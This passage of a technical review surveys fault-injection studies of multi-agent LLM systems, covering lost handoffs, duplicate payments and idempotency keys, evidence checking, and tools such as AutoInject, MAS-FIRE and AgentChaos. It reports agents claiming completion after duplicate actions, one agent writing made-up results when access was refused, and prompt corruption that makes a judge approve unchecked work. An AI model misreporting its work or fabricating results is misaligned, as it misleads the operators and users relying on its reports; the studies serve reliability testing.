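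Wang and colleagues attribute the 53% to "a flat topology" and explain that an alternative path preserved the evidence. The explanation is right, but the result is nearly inevitable. The extra path in Flat carries the evidence as it was before the interceptor changed it, so the injected fault cannot affect that copy. Much of the comparison therefore confirms that a second copy arrives if nothing interferes with it. The choice of faults then increases the advantage, because five of the six faults in the main experiment hit the handoff, the only place where the extra path can help. If requests, observations and handoffs were lost equally often, the average gain would be about 22 points.

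The comparison is still informative because the Decision agent has to use the intact copy. It almost always did in Admin, but in Shopping 0% to 53.3% of Flat runs succeeded after a lost handoff, depending on the model.

In a real system, both copies may well pass through the same queue or network connection, so a single outage would stop both. In lineage-driven fault injection, an older method for finding such combinations of faults, the tester starts from a successful run, works out which events made it succeed, and looks for a set of faults that would have prevented all of them. *Feedback-based, Automated Failure Testing of Microservice-based Applications* (2019) gives the example of a ratings service and a cache that can stand in for it. Turning off the service alone shows only that the cache works, so the next test turns off both. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends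 applying the same principle to agent systems by placing faults around the events that support the good outcome instead of at random moments.

The extra path also does little to reduce silent failures. Among runs with complete records, 17.6% of Sequential runs and 16.6% of Flat runs failed silently. Flat had far fewer failures overall, so silent failures made up 51.6% of its total. An operator who adds a second path will probably see far fewer error messages but about as many unnoticed failures.

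Changing the language model made much less difference than changing the topology. Zhou and colleagues ran 1,408 fault cases with every combination of model and topology. Switching to a different model turned between 0.2% and 4.5% of the failures into successes, while switching to the Flat topology did so for between 19.3% and 27.0%. This is unsurprising, because no model can report evidence it never received. The model mattered more when the evidence was available. With the Flat topology, faults caused between 36.8% and 61.6% of otherwise successful tasks to fail, depending on which of the three models was used.

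Iannillo and colleagues found a similar result with faults in tool replies. The 120-billion-parameter version of an open model lost about the same share of its score as the 20-billion-parameter version. Neither study includes the strongest current models, which might be better at detecting and requesting missing information.

### Correct answers that count as failures

The Reddit run with the three missing fields counted as a failure even though its final answer matched the expected answer word for word. For tasks that depend on evidence, Zhou and colleagues could require a run to deliver the supporting evidence as well as the right answer, and this run delivered only the answer.

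There is good reason for such a strict standard. If the checker in the web shop approves version 2.4 based on half a scan report, the approval is unjustified even if 2.4 happens to be safe. But the finding that 80.2% of faults end in task failure doesn't necessarily mean that the agents got four out of five tasks wrong. In Shopping, the agents may have completed the action on the website before the fault corrupted the evidence for it. Corrupted evidence made 99.6% of the Shopping runs fail with the Flat topology. The paper doesn't report how many failed runs had the right answer, so readers can't calculate the failure rate by the ordinary standard.

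With the Flat topology, partial content led to failure in every SWE-bench run, while corruption led to failure in only 3.1%. This is odd because the extra path had delivered the complete evidence to the Decision agent, which should have coped with both faults if access to information were all that mattered. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the evidence these tasks require. The scoring may also explain it, since a run may have counted as a failure once the Verifier accepted an incomplete message, whatever the Decision agent knew.

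The same caution applies to the 76.2% figure for partial content. Most of the failures after partial content came without a warning, but some of those failures may have been correct answers with incomplete support. That possibility matters a great deal to someone who wants to know how often agents give users wrong answers, but it hardly matters for testing a safety check, because the test is looking for any approval without the required evidence.

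### Sending again and looking again

In a separate study of 1,098 runs, Zhou and colleagues compared two kinds of protection. The first, resubmission with duplicate suppression, resends messages that didn't arrive and discards duplicates. The second checks the content of the evidence and, if something is missing or inconsistent, fetches the information again from its source.

Each protection worked against the faults it was meant for. Resubmission and duplicate suppression raised the success rate from 0% to 100% when messages were lost or duplicated, but did little about bad evidence. Evidence checking raised it from 55.6% to 100% when content was partial and from 50.0% to 100% when evidence had a corrupted identity. Of the 106 failures without protection, resubmission and duplicate suppression prevented 67.9% and evidence checking prevented the other 32.1%, with no overlap.

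The teams in the main experiment evidently had no mechanism for resubmitting lost messages. Resubmission worked, and it is routine in network software, so a developer could avoid many of the failures caused by lost messages with little effort. It takes more care when the message triggers an action such as a payment or a deployment, because the action could be carried out twice. The application also has to suppress duplicates itself. Saltzer and colleagues point out that when an application repeats a request itself, the network treats the two requests as different messages and cannot detect that one is superfluous.

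Resubmission can't help against partial content, because the sender gets no sign that anything went wrong. Forwarding the same damaged evidence again doesn't help either, so the receiver needs a fresh observation. In a test on Reddit tasks, checking the content and fetching it again raised the success rate from 44.4% to 77.8% for partial content and from 33.3% to 77.8% for corruption, matching the rate in runs without faults.

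Checking evidence can be worthwhile even when the final result is right without it. In one set of runs with the Flat topology, every task succeeded despite the faults, but in 97.2% of the runs an agent along the way had accepted evidence it should have rejected. These wrong acceptances did not count as failures in these runs, and they disappeared with evidence checking. In the web shop, the checker's approval could be such an acceptance.

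Fetching information again works only if the fault doesn't also affect the second attempt. Zhou and colleagues tested this limit by extending the fault step by step, with 18 runs for each combination. The table shows how many runs succeeded without protection and with both protections.

| Where the fault strikes | Sequential, without and with protection | Flat, without and with protection |
|---|---|---|
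| First evidence handoff only | 0 and 18 | 18 and 18 |
| First handoff and every recovery delivery | 0 and 0 | 18 and 18 |
| All evidence paths | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

With protection, every Sequential run that would otherwise have failed succeeded when the fault struck only the first handoff, but none did when it also struck the fresh evidence. Flat needed no protection while its extra path was intact, and it lost its advantage once the fault reached that path too. The strict scoring affects these results as well. The agents' actions on the website succeeded in all these conditions, and where the success count was zero, the runs failed because no trustworthy evidence of the action reached the decision.

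The extra work in normal operation can be small. If the system fetches the evidence again only after a failed check, rather than every time, a clean run makes two fewer web requests, a reduction of 15.4% with the Sequential topology and 13.3% with Flat.

A second look has to meet further conditions before it can correct a mistake. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) requires valid evidence against an injected falsehood to come from a source with at least as much authority, concern the same item in the same state, be independent of the fault, and be enough to contradict the false statement. A second scan report on version 2.3 would not meet these conditions if the question was whether version 2.4 is safe.

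The evidence also has to arrive before the agent acts. He and colleagues injected faults into 1,191 runs of simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, where the agents decided what to look up. In 44 runs, an agent relied on false information and valid evidence against it appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the information in 17 of those runs and afterwards in the other 27. In one typical case, an agent told a customer that a flight change had gone through and only then read the unchanged reservation. A worker that deploys version 2.4 before reading the full scan report makes the same mistake. The deployment tool could prevent this by refusing every request until the evidence check has passed.

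## Tool calls whose result never arrives

Resending a tool call that pays, posts or deploys something is risky, because the tool may already have acted. When an agent gets no reply within its time limit, the request may never have reached the tool, the tool may have acted but its reply was lost, or the tool may still be working. The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases, even though it should retry if the request never arrived, move on if the tool has acted, and wait if the tool is still working.

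### Paying an invoice twice

Suppose an agent in the web shop has to pay invoice 17, which is for 400 euros, from an account that holds 1,000 euros.

1. The agent asks the payment service to pay 400 euros for invoice 17.
2. The service makes the payment, which leaves 600 euros in the account.
3. The service's confirmation gets lost on the way back.
4. The agent's time limit expires, and it sees a timeout.
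5. The agent sends the request again.
6. The service treats the request as a new payment, and the balance drops to 200 euros.
7. The confirmation arrives this time, and the agent reports that it has paid the invoice.

The shop has now paid 800 euros for a 400-euro invoice, and the agent's log shows one failed attempt followed by one successful payment.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes this pattern in a notation that records what happened separately from what the caller observed. Here, two payments were made, but the caller observed one unknown outcome and one success. The alternatives to retrying are also risky. If the agent assumes the payment went through and closes the invoice, the supplier may never get the money. If it requests a refund to be safe, it may get back money it never paid.

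### Looking before retrying

An agent can often avoid the double payment by checking the list of past payments before it retries. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested how well this works with nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In 25,930 runs, single agents did office tasks with simulated services such as billing, e-mail and deployment. The test software injected faults into the services and kept its own record of every action that took effect, so the results don't depend on what the agents reported.

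Checking the records before retrying works when the tool has acted and only the reply is missing. The six models that Li classes as frontier models repeated the action in 0.5% of these runs, and two weaker models did so in 18%. When the tool acted but returned a server error, the figures were 8% and 47%. Every task ended with an instruction to do each action exactly once. When Li removed that instruction for six of the models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that the agents could resolve by checking the records.

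An agent that checks whether a request took effect before retrying it can still duplicate the action if the original request is in progress. Li made some requests time out and then take effect 90 simulated seconds after the agent sent them. An agent that checked immediately found no payment and paid again, and then the original payment also went through. The frontier models duplicated the action in 56% of these runs.

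In all 123 runs in which an agent waited at least a minute before retrying, the retry caused a duplicate. Nearly all of these runs involved a service whose records were slow to update. For example, a sent e-mail could take two minutes to appear in the Sent folder. If it went out 90 seconds after the tool call, it might not appear there until three and a half minutes after the call, when the agent had already checked the folder and sent another.

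Li proves that checking can't solve this problem unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in progress. If a payment request has vanished, the agent can finish its task only by retrying, say after ten minutes. If the request is instead slow and takes effect after eleven minutes, the agent sees the same thing for the first ten minutes, so it still retries and pays twice.

Waiting before checking works if the delay has a short, known limit. With the 90-second delay, requiring agents to wait at least two minutes before checking led to exactly one action in 99% of runs. When the delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait raised the share of runs with exactly one action to only 84%, and the average task took 50 simulated minutes.

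The frontier models caused duplicates less often with a service that offered no way to look up past actions (13%) than with services that offered one (28% or more). In that case, they usually asked a simulated human operator, who always knew what had happened. A real operator might help less.

### What an idempotency key does

An idempotency key is a label that the caller attaches to a request so that the service can recognise a repeat. In the invoice example, the agent sends the key "invoice-17" with its original request. The service pays the 400 euros and stores the key with the result. When the retry arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result without paying again, so the balance stays at 600 euros and the agent gets its confirmation. This also works if the original request is still in progress when the agent retries, because only the first request the service handles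 changes the balance.

Li measured the benefit by giving four of the models two versions of the same services. The normal version accepted a key for only two of the eleven kinds of action that are unsafe to repeat, while the other accepted one for all eleven. The table shows how often the agents' tasks ended with a duplicate.

| Fault | Few actions accept keys | All actions accept keys |
|---|---|---|
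| Timeout, although the action had run | 9% | 4% |
| Server error, although the action had run | 21% | 6% |
| Timeout, and the action ran later | 61% | 9% |
| Timeout halfway through a batch | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

When the network delivers a request twice, the agent sees an ordinary success message, so it has no reason to check for a duplicate. Only an idempotency key on the original request can prevent the duplicate. When every action accepted keys, the agents attached them in 98% of the runs with a fault.

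Software that connects agents to tools often can't detect whether a tool accepts a key. Trofimov and Novikov examined the descriptions of 98,291 tools from servers in the official registry of the Model Context Protocol. The protocol has four yes-or-no labels for tools, one of which marks a tool as safe to call repeatedly, but none provides a key. A tool can list a key among its inputs, but developers have to check each tool to find out. About 26% of the tools had no labels, and this share rises to 47% when one publisher, which supplied 45% of the tools and labelled all of them, is excluded. Trofimov and Novikov didn't call any of the tools, so some may prevent duplicates even though their descriptions don't mention it.

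### How keys fail

A key prevents a double payment only if the retry carries the same key. If the software derives the key from the text of the request, a reworded retry gets a different key and the service pays twice, just as the mail tool announced version 2.4 twice. If the agent keeps the key but changes the request, a service that follows the rules of the payment company Stripe rejects the retry. The rejection prevents a double payment, but the agent still doesn't know whether the first payment went through.

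An agent may also make up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one. When requests were slow and every action accepted keys, Li found that agents reused the original key in 432 retries, none of which caused a duplicate. They used a new key in two retries, and both caused a duplicate. The more common mistake was leaving the key out of the original request. This preceded another 56 retries, 68% of which led to a duplicate. Li suggests that the software around the model should assign one key to each intended action and overwrite any other key the model supplies.

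The key can also get lost when one agent takes over a task from another. Suppose the paying agent updates the shared task list only after it receives a confirmation. It sends the payment with a random key and crashes before the reply arrives. A second agent takes over and reads "invoice 17: unpaid" in the task list. It never saw a timeout, so it has no particular reason to check for an earlier payment, and it starts a new one with its own key. The service can't connect the two requests, so another 400 euros leave the account.

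Li's runs had one agent each and didn't include such a takeover, but the double payment follows from how keys work. The paying agent could prevent it by writing the key into the shared state before sending the request, or both agents could derive the key from the invoice number. A key made only of the supplier's name and the amount would be too general, because the service would ignore next month's invoice for the same sum.

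### Finding out what happened

Even when a key prevents a second payment, the agent still has to find out whether the first one went through. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tests these two problems separately in a runtime, the software that carries out the tool calls a model proposes. Xu injects ten kinds of fault, most at a fixed point before or after the *effect*, the change that the tool makes.

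| Position | Faults |
|---|---|
| Before the effect | Invalid or outdated authorisation; crash after the runtime has registered the action; crash just before the effect |
| After the effect | Lost or late reply; crash before the runtime records completion; error while saving the evidence; error while recording completion |
| Other | Pause or sudden stop; repeated request; tampering with the saved evidence |

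The proposed actions came from GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which each responded twice to 24 test cases. Xu saved these 96 responses and replayed them in 7,513 trials on a Windows machine and another 7,513 on a Linux machine. No model ran during the trials, so the study shows how the runtime handles faults but not how an agent reacts to them.

The full runtime records each action in a ledger before sending it and attaches a key that the target system checks. After a crash, it queries the target to check whether the action took effect, a step called reconciliation. Xu counts a *recovery* only if the restarted runtime reaches the correct final state without help from a human operator, so a runtime that avoids a duplicate payment but has not determined whether any payment went through does not qualify.

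The results were the same on both machines:

| Version of the runtime | Repeated effects | Unknown outcomes after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Each of three simpler versions | 117 of 200 | 34 of 100 |
| Full version | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 |
| Full version without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 |
| Full version without the ledger | 0 of 300 | 0 of 100 |

Keys eliminated the repeated effects, but without reconciliation the outcome remained unknown after every crash. Xu could not confirm that the lost and late replies in the original trials had occurred, so he tested them in 500 supplementary trials per machine. Each simpler version repeated the effect in 66 of 100 trials, and the full version never did. Without reconciliation, the outcome was unknown in every completed trial.

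In the simpler versions, an action that had a precondition never took effect twice. The target moved a case to its next state only if the case was still in the previous state, so it rejected the repeated call. A payment service could do the same by accepting payments only for unpaid invoices.

Removing the ledger reduced recoveries from 300 of 300 to 200 of 300. In another comparison, it left all 170 effects without a completed ledger entry, but that is true almost by definition when there is no ledger.

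Li also proves that a caller that keeps resending a request with the same key until it gets an answer will carry out the action exactly once, which seems to contradict the title of Xu's paper. However, Li assumes that the service answers a repeat with the original result, so the caller also learns what happened. Xu's full runtime does not resend an action that its ledger lists as unfinished. It reports the outcome as unknown, and only reconciliation can settle it. The version without the ledger passes repeats on to the target, which is probably why it had no unknown outcomes. A caller can therefore learn the outcome by retrying with the same key, but only if it still has the key and the service returns the original result instead of just discarding the repeat.

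The full runtime handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version. It blocked all 100 actions with invalid authorisation, but so did two of the simpler versions. It does not mark an action as complete without saved evidence, and when Xu made the saving fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. These results come from one runtime, running on one machine at a time against a test database. Xu has not published the code or the full records.

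### When every call succeeds

A workflow can go wrong even if every reply arrives. In an example by Trofimov and Novikov, an agent has 1,500 euros for a trip and books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same moment to save time. Both bookings succeed, but together they cost 100 euros more than the budget. The agent cancels the hotel but can't get a refund for the flight, so the customer has paid for a flight but has no trip.

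Trofimov and Novikov list eight patterns of this kind. An unknown outcome can lead to the double payment, the missing payment or the unfounded refund described above. A workflow that changes course can leave the effects of an earlier step in place, as with the flight. It can also act too early, such as by sending a job offer before an approval that never comes. It can rely on something temporary, such as a room reservation that another part of the workflow then releases. Two agents can publish incompatible versions of the same file, or a supplier can act on an offer that the company later withdraws.

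An idempotency key prevents only the double payment. To avoid the stranded flight, the agent would need to get a price quote or a temporary hold before it commits to anything. The list is theoretical and uses constructed examples, so it doesn't show how often each pattern occurs.

### How the error reaches the agent

The way software presents an error message affects what an agent does after a failed call. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested this with 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. An agent should repeat the call after a temporary error, correct the input if the error names a wrong one, and stop and tell the user if permission is missing.

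When a temporary error appeared only in the tool's reply, as errors normally do, five of the six models in the first study repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers moved errors into a note in the user's message, the same five models almost always repeated or corrected the call as they should.

The note's position also affected whether Llama-3.3-70B stopped after errors it could not fix. The model stopped after 95% of these errors when it saw only the tool's reply. It stopped after 2% when the note replaced the record of the failed call, and after all of them when the record stayed and a note with the same wording followed in a new message.

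Woo and colleagues built that last form into the software that runs the model. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with faulty tools, it raised the success rate after explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on 24 longer tasks from another benchmark. In a small test, a data service refused a coding agent access. With the note, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent reported the problem in 67% of runs with one model and 50% with the other, and wrote a file of made-up results in 33% and 50% of runs, respectively.

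The note could do harm when a payment confirmation is lost. Unless the software recognises the program that runs the agent, it generally classifies "timed out" as a temporary error. After a temporary error, the note reads, "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." An agent that follows this advice may pay the invoice twice. Woo and colleagues warn of this risk and would limit the advice to calls that are safe to repeat, but they did not measure duplicates.

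A reassuring message can also cause duplicates. Li added a safeguard that checked for earlier actions before allowing an identical retry, and told the model about it. In the runs with slow requests, the rate at which GPT-6 Sol asked the human operator for help then fell from 12% to 3%, but its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%, because the safeguard couldn't detect requests in progress either. When the software instead retried failed calls automatically without telling the model, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

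### Timeouts that are always safe to retry

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) simulates timeouts by returning an error message without running the tool. Advice to retry would do well in such a test because the timed-out calls never take effect. The benchmark has light, medium and heavy fault profiles, in which about 5–10%, 15–20% and 25–30% of tool calls fail. The experiments used only the medium profile, which mixes timeouts with rate limits (refusals because of too many requests), incomplete replies, changed data formats and outdated data.

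Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both long since superseded, in a total of 1,280 runs on scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping tasks. The two models' overall success rates differed by 0.6 percentage points. In a separate comparison of fault types, agents completed 98.75% of tasks with timeouts alone, 97.5% with incomplete replies, 96.25% with mixed faults and 93.75% with rate limits. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so the gap between timeouts and rate limits is four runs. Agents that simply alternated between reasoning and tool calls recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and agents that also reflected on their mistakes recovered from 35 of 52.

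The high score for timeouts shows that agents retry, but it doesn't establish whether retrying is safe. The benchmark checks only the final state, and its calendar appears to hold one entry per time slot, so a second booking of the same meeting would not show up in that state.

### Several agents using the same tool

Li, Woo and colleagues, and Gupta all tested single agents, and Xu replayed actions one at a time. Teams face the same ambiguity about whether a timed-out call took effect, because it arises between the caller and the tool, however many callers there are. Idempotency keys also protect teams, because the service compares the keys regardless of which agent sent the request.

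The low duplicate rates after a lost reply probably don't carry over to multi-agent systems. They depend on an agent that sees the timeout and checks the records, and an agent that takes over from shared state may never learn of the timeout. Checking also becomes less reliable. A single agent that finds a payment of 400 euros can usually assume it made the payment, but in a team, another agent may have made it for a different invoice. If the first agent then closes its own invoice as paid, the supplier gets nothing. To prevent this, the payment record has to include the invoice number or the key.

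Only the agent whose call failed sees the note that Woo and colleagues add, and only for one step, because the software doesn't save the note in the conversation history. An agent that reads the history later sees only the original error.

Other agents often rely on the calling agent's report. In Li's main experiment, agents caused one or more duplicates in 1,279 runs and reported the task as completed in 90% of those runs. A planner that read those reports would have no reason to look for a double payment. If somebody notices it and gets a refund, that can't undo what other agents have done in the meantime, such as ordering less stock because the account looked low.

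A ledger like Xu's could solve some of these problems if all the agents shared it. Each agent would have to check for an entry and add one in a single step, or two agents could both find no entry for invoice 17 and both pay it. Xu did not test the ledger with several machines or with agents that act at arbitrary moments.

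## Agent outputs that are wrong, cut short or empty

An agent can write something wrong even if every message and tool call gets through. In the web shop, the worker may report that it has closed a security hole when it hasn't, or the company that runs its language model may send back half a sentence. Three fault-injection tools imitate such outputs. AutoInject writes mistakes into one agent's messages. MAS-FIRE can also change prompts and reroute messages. AgentChaos damages the replies that agents receive from their language models.

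### Mistakes written into messages

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced AutoInject, the earliest of the three. AutoInject intercepts an agent's messages and replaces some lines or sentences with wrong ones written by GPT-3.5. The message error rate, P_m, is the probability that AutoInject damages a given message. The within-message error rate, P_e, is the share of lines it replaces in a damaged message.

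Suppose the worker sends the checker ten messages, each with 50 lines of code. On average, AutoInject damages 10 × 50 × P_m × P_e lines. With the default settings of P_m = 1.0 and P_e = 0.2, that is 100 of the 500 lines, ten in each message. With P_m = 0.6 and P_e = 0.2, the average is 60 lines, spread over about six messages. With P_m = 0.2 and P_e = 0.6, the average is also 60 lines, but they are in about two messages, with 30 wrong lines each.

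Concentrated damage can do less harm. When Huang and colleagues raised P_e from 0.4 to 0.6, three of the six systems they tested got better results. The researchers attribute this to other agents noticing the mistakes and asking for a correction.

The six systems used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, both now old models, for programming, maths, translation and text evaluation. One agent at a time was faulty. Performance fell by an average of 23.7% in the two linear systems, where each agent passes its work to the next. It fell by an average of 10.5% in the two flat systems, where the agents talk back and forth as equals (Zhou and colleagues use "Flat" to mean something else), and 5.5% in the two hierarchical systems, where a higher-level agent sees the answers of several others.

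Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical systems' advantage to the higher-level agent, which can discard a bad answer because it also sees better ones. In the debate system MAD, for instance, the faulty agent was a debater, and the judge worked correctly. The paper's conclusion gives different figures for the hierarchical systems, 12.1% and 9.2%, so the size of the gaps between the three structures is less reliable than their order, which was the same with both models.

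Most systems coped better with broken syntax than with code that runs but does the wrong thing, such as a loop that starts at 1 instead of 0. Agents also trusted comments more than code. When a faulty program included a comment that the bug had been fixed, agents in all six systems accepted it. A checker that reads the worker's comments as well as its code could approve version 2.4 for the same reason.

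Two additions, the Challenger and the Inspector, undid most of the damage. The Challenger is a passage in each agent's prompt that tells it to question what the others send, and the Inspector is an extra agent that reads and corrects every message. In Self-collaboration, a linear team of three agents, AutoInject cut the share of programming tasks solved from 76.2% to 40.9%. Using both additions raised it to 73.8%, recovering 93% of the loss. The 96.4% recovery in the paper's abstract comes from AutoTransform, a second tool that rewrites an agent's prompt so that the agent makes hidden mistakes itself.

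### Changed prompts, responses and routes

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 15 types of fault and also recorded how the agents responded. It injects the faults in three ways.

| Mechanism | Fault types | Example | In the web shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a prompt | 4 | Blind trust | The checker's standing instructions now tell it to accept whatever the worker sends |
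| Rewriting a response | 8 | Memory loss | The worker's message history no longer includes the planner's instruction to use only the test server |
| Rerouting messages | 3 | Message storm | "Release 2.4" reaches the worker fifty times |

To simulate blind trust, MAS-FIRE edits an agent's system prompt (the standing instructions that define its role) before the agent starts. It then inserts mistakes into the work the agent receives, because blind trust does no harm when that work is correct.

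To simulate memory loss, MAS-FIRE uses a simple program that shortens the conversation history by a fixed rule, such as deleting the earliest messages or all messages from one agent. For faults that depend on meaning, such as a made-up fact or a plan that calls for a tool that doesn't exist, it has another language model, GPT-5-mini, rewrite the response so that it still reads well.

A message storm copies one message many times without changing its content. The other two rerouting faults return messages to their sender or deliver them to agents they don't concern.

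Jia and colleagues ran three systems, each with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3:

| System | How it works | Tasks | Solved without a fault (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | A chain of roles with a shared pool of messages | 164 programming problems | 99.0%, 89.0% |
| Table-Critic | A judge checks each answer and sends wrong ones back for refinement | 400 questions about tables | 87.0%, 78.3% |
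| Camel | A "user" agent and an "assistant" agent take turns | 251 purchases in a simulated online shop | 37.8%, 33.0% |

The main measure is the robustness score, the share of tasks solved without a fault that the system still solves with one. If a system solves 80 tasks without a fault and still solves 60 of them with one, its score is 75%. Three other rates measure repair. The occurrence rate is the share of tasks in which the system responded to the fault, and the local success rate is the share of those responses that repaired it. The success rate is, among tasks with a response, the share that ended successfully.

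The robustness score makes faults look somewhat worse than they are, because it relies on one clean run per task and agents vary from run to run. This matters most for Camel, which solved so few tasks that some of its successes were probably luck, and a second clean run would have shown how many.

### Pipelines and loops

MAS-FIRE claims in its abstract that closed-loop designs, in which agents check and revise their work, neutralise over 40% of the faults that make linear workflows collapse. The results contain no such count of faults. The closest figure is for faulty plans, where Table-Critic's robustness score stayed above 89% and MetaGPT's fell as low as 43.8%, a gap of about 45 percentage points in the share of tasks saved.

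The comparison also involves different systems doing different work. MetaGPT wrote programs while Table-Critic answered questions about tables, and nobody ran the same tasks with and without a loop. MetaGPT's lowest score came when it used DeepSeek-V3. With GPT-5, it scored 55.9% under impossible plans. A loop probably helps, because Table-Critic's judge can send a wrong answer back, whereas the next agent in MetaGPT's chain builds on the wrong plan.

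The loop helped much less when the user's instructions were vague or contradictory. Table-Critic's score in those cases was between 16.7% and 40.5%, and MetaGPT's was at most 13.7%. All the agents share the user's instructions, so a judge checks an answer against the same flawed instructions that the other agents followed.

When important information went missing, MetaGPT scored above 90%, compared with about 67% for Camel. MetaGPT's agents could look up what they needed in the shared message pool. Bu and colleagues similarly found that later agents can repair an earlier mistake when they have access to the original problem.

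MetaGPT also kept a score above 93% under the rerouting faults, which Jia and colleagues could inject only into MetaGPT because the other systems lack a communication module. MetaGPT's software uses fixed rules to filter out copies and irrelevant messages, which the agents don't need. The faults were different in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, where 80.2% ended in failure. Most of them removed or damaged evidence that the agents needed, and a filter can't restore it.

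### A judge that follows orders

The most surprising result is that Table-Critic withstood blind trust far better with DeepSeek-V3 than with GPT-5, the stronger model. Jia and colleagues changed the judge's prompt to tell the judge to accept answers without checking them, then planted mistakes in the reasoning behind the answers. With GPT-5, the system still solved 22 of the 348 tasks it had solved without the fault, a robustness score of 6.3%. With DeepSeek-V3, it still solved 221 of 313, or 70.6%.

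Jia and colleagues attribute the gap to how strictly each model follows instructions. GPT-5 followed the corrupted prompt and let the mistakes through. DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and challenged the suspicious answers, which started the correction loop. They add that the GPT-5 judge accepted wrong reasoning in about 93.68% of its failed cases. That is exactly 100 minus 6.32, so it is probably the overall failure rate rather than separate evidence for their explanation.

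An earlier result supports the explanation, though. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, AutoTransform reduced performance by 11.4% with GPT-3.5 and by 18.2% with GPT-4o. That damage depended on the faulty agent following its prompt, and GPT-3.5 tended to stop following the instruction to make hidden mistakes. AutoInject doesn't depend on this because it changes the messages directly, and it did about the same damage with both models (12.1% and 11.3%).

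This result suggests that safety checks should not exist only in a prompt. In the web shop, the deployment tool could require a scan report for version 2.4 whatever the checker says, so that a corrupted prompt alone could not put an unscanned version live. The result is not a good reason to choose a less obedient model. DeepSeek-V3 rescued tasks by disregarding its instructions, but doing so would be dangerous if the instruction were "never approve a version without a scan".

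The case for hierarchies and loops is limited because a judge protects a system from other agents' mistakes only while the judge itself is sound. The structure contained the damage when Huang and colleagues made a debater faulty, but with GPT-5 it was nearly useless when Jia and colleagues corrupted the judge.

The weaker model did not always do better. Under blind trust, neither model recovered any tasks in MetaGPT or Camel. When Jia and colleagues gave an agent conflicting roles in Table-Critic, DeepSeek-V3 again did better, but only by 91.1% to 79.3%. GPT-5 did better when MetaGPT's agents received made-up facts, scoring 45.3% against 23.3%, because it compared the facts with the original task. Both models are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may handle a suspicious system prompt differently.

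### Four sources of fault tolerance

Four of the researchers read the logs and listed what agents did after each fault. GPT-5 then labelled the remaining logs, and its labels agreed closely with human labels (kappa of 0.94). Jia and colleagues sorted these behaviors into four tiers by the source of the system's resistance.

| Tier | What provides the protection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | The system's structure, such as retries, critique loops or votes | For tool faults, systems responded in at least 85% of tasks and repaired the fault every time they did. More than 61% of those tasks succeeded |
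| Rule | Fixed program logic, such as discarding duplicates | MetaGPT caught every rerouting fault, and more than 93% of tasks succeeded |
| Prompt | Clear instructions about roles and limits | With conflicting roles, 24–32% of tasks succeeded in MetaGPT and 79–91% in Table-Critic |
| Reasoning | The model's own ability to notice contradictions or fill gaps | This was the main defence against made-up facts and flawed instructions, with mixed success |

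The tiers help a developer find what to repair. In some runs, an agent recognised that its instructions contradicted each other but had no way to ask the user. The reasoning tier had worked but the mechanism tier had failed, so a better model would not have helped.

The response rates are harder to interpret. Jia and colleagues define a response as detecting something abnormal and acting on it, and they report one in 100% of tasks at the prompt and reasoning tiers. Under blind trust, MetaGPT has a response rate of 100% and a success rate of 0%. They explain that changing a system prompt always triggers a prompt-level response, so the 100% follows from the definition and doesn't show that any agent noticed a problem.

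### Damaged replies from the language model

AutoInject and MAS-FIRE mostly imitate agents that reason badly, while AgentChaos imitates a faulty model endpoint. According to the project's web page, *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* (2026), AgentChaos alters the part of the software that sends web requests over HTTP. The agent's request goes to the real model, and AgentChaos replaces the reply with a damaged one before the agent reads it. The agent's own code stays the same, and a log keeps both versions of the reply.

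AgentChaos has six basic types of fault, in three groups adapted from the classification of Avižienis and colleagues:

| Group | Fault | What the agent receives | A natural cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Error | A server error | An overloaded server |
| Crash | Timeout | A timeout | A congested network |
| Omission | Empty | A reply with no content | A safety filter |
| Omission | Truncate | A reply cut off at 30% of its length | A limit on reply length |
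| Value | Corrupt | Garbled characters | A wrong text encoding |
| Value | Schema | The wrong format, such as a web page | A parsing error |

Each fault can affect either the text of a reply or the tool call in it, with one of four timing strategies. *Single* damages one reply, *persistent* damages every reply, *intermittent* damages each reply with a probability of 30%, and *burst* damages the first three. Six faults, two targets and four strategies make 48 configurations. Another eight combine several faults, and nine test a fault at a particular point in the run, for a total of 65.

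AgentChaos's strategies resemble AutoInject's message error rate. A persistent fault corresponds to P_m = 1 and an intermittent one to P_m = 0.3, except that AgentChaos can damage the replies to every agent. In a task that needs ten calls to the model, the chance that an intermittent fault damages at least one reply is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

### How much the damage costs

The main measure is the drop in pass@1, the share of tasks solved at the first attempt. The table shows this drop in percentage points on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, averaged over fault configurations.

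| System | Structure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder | Pipeline | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| MAD | Debate | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoGen | Coder and executor in a loop | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
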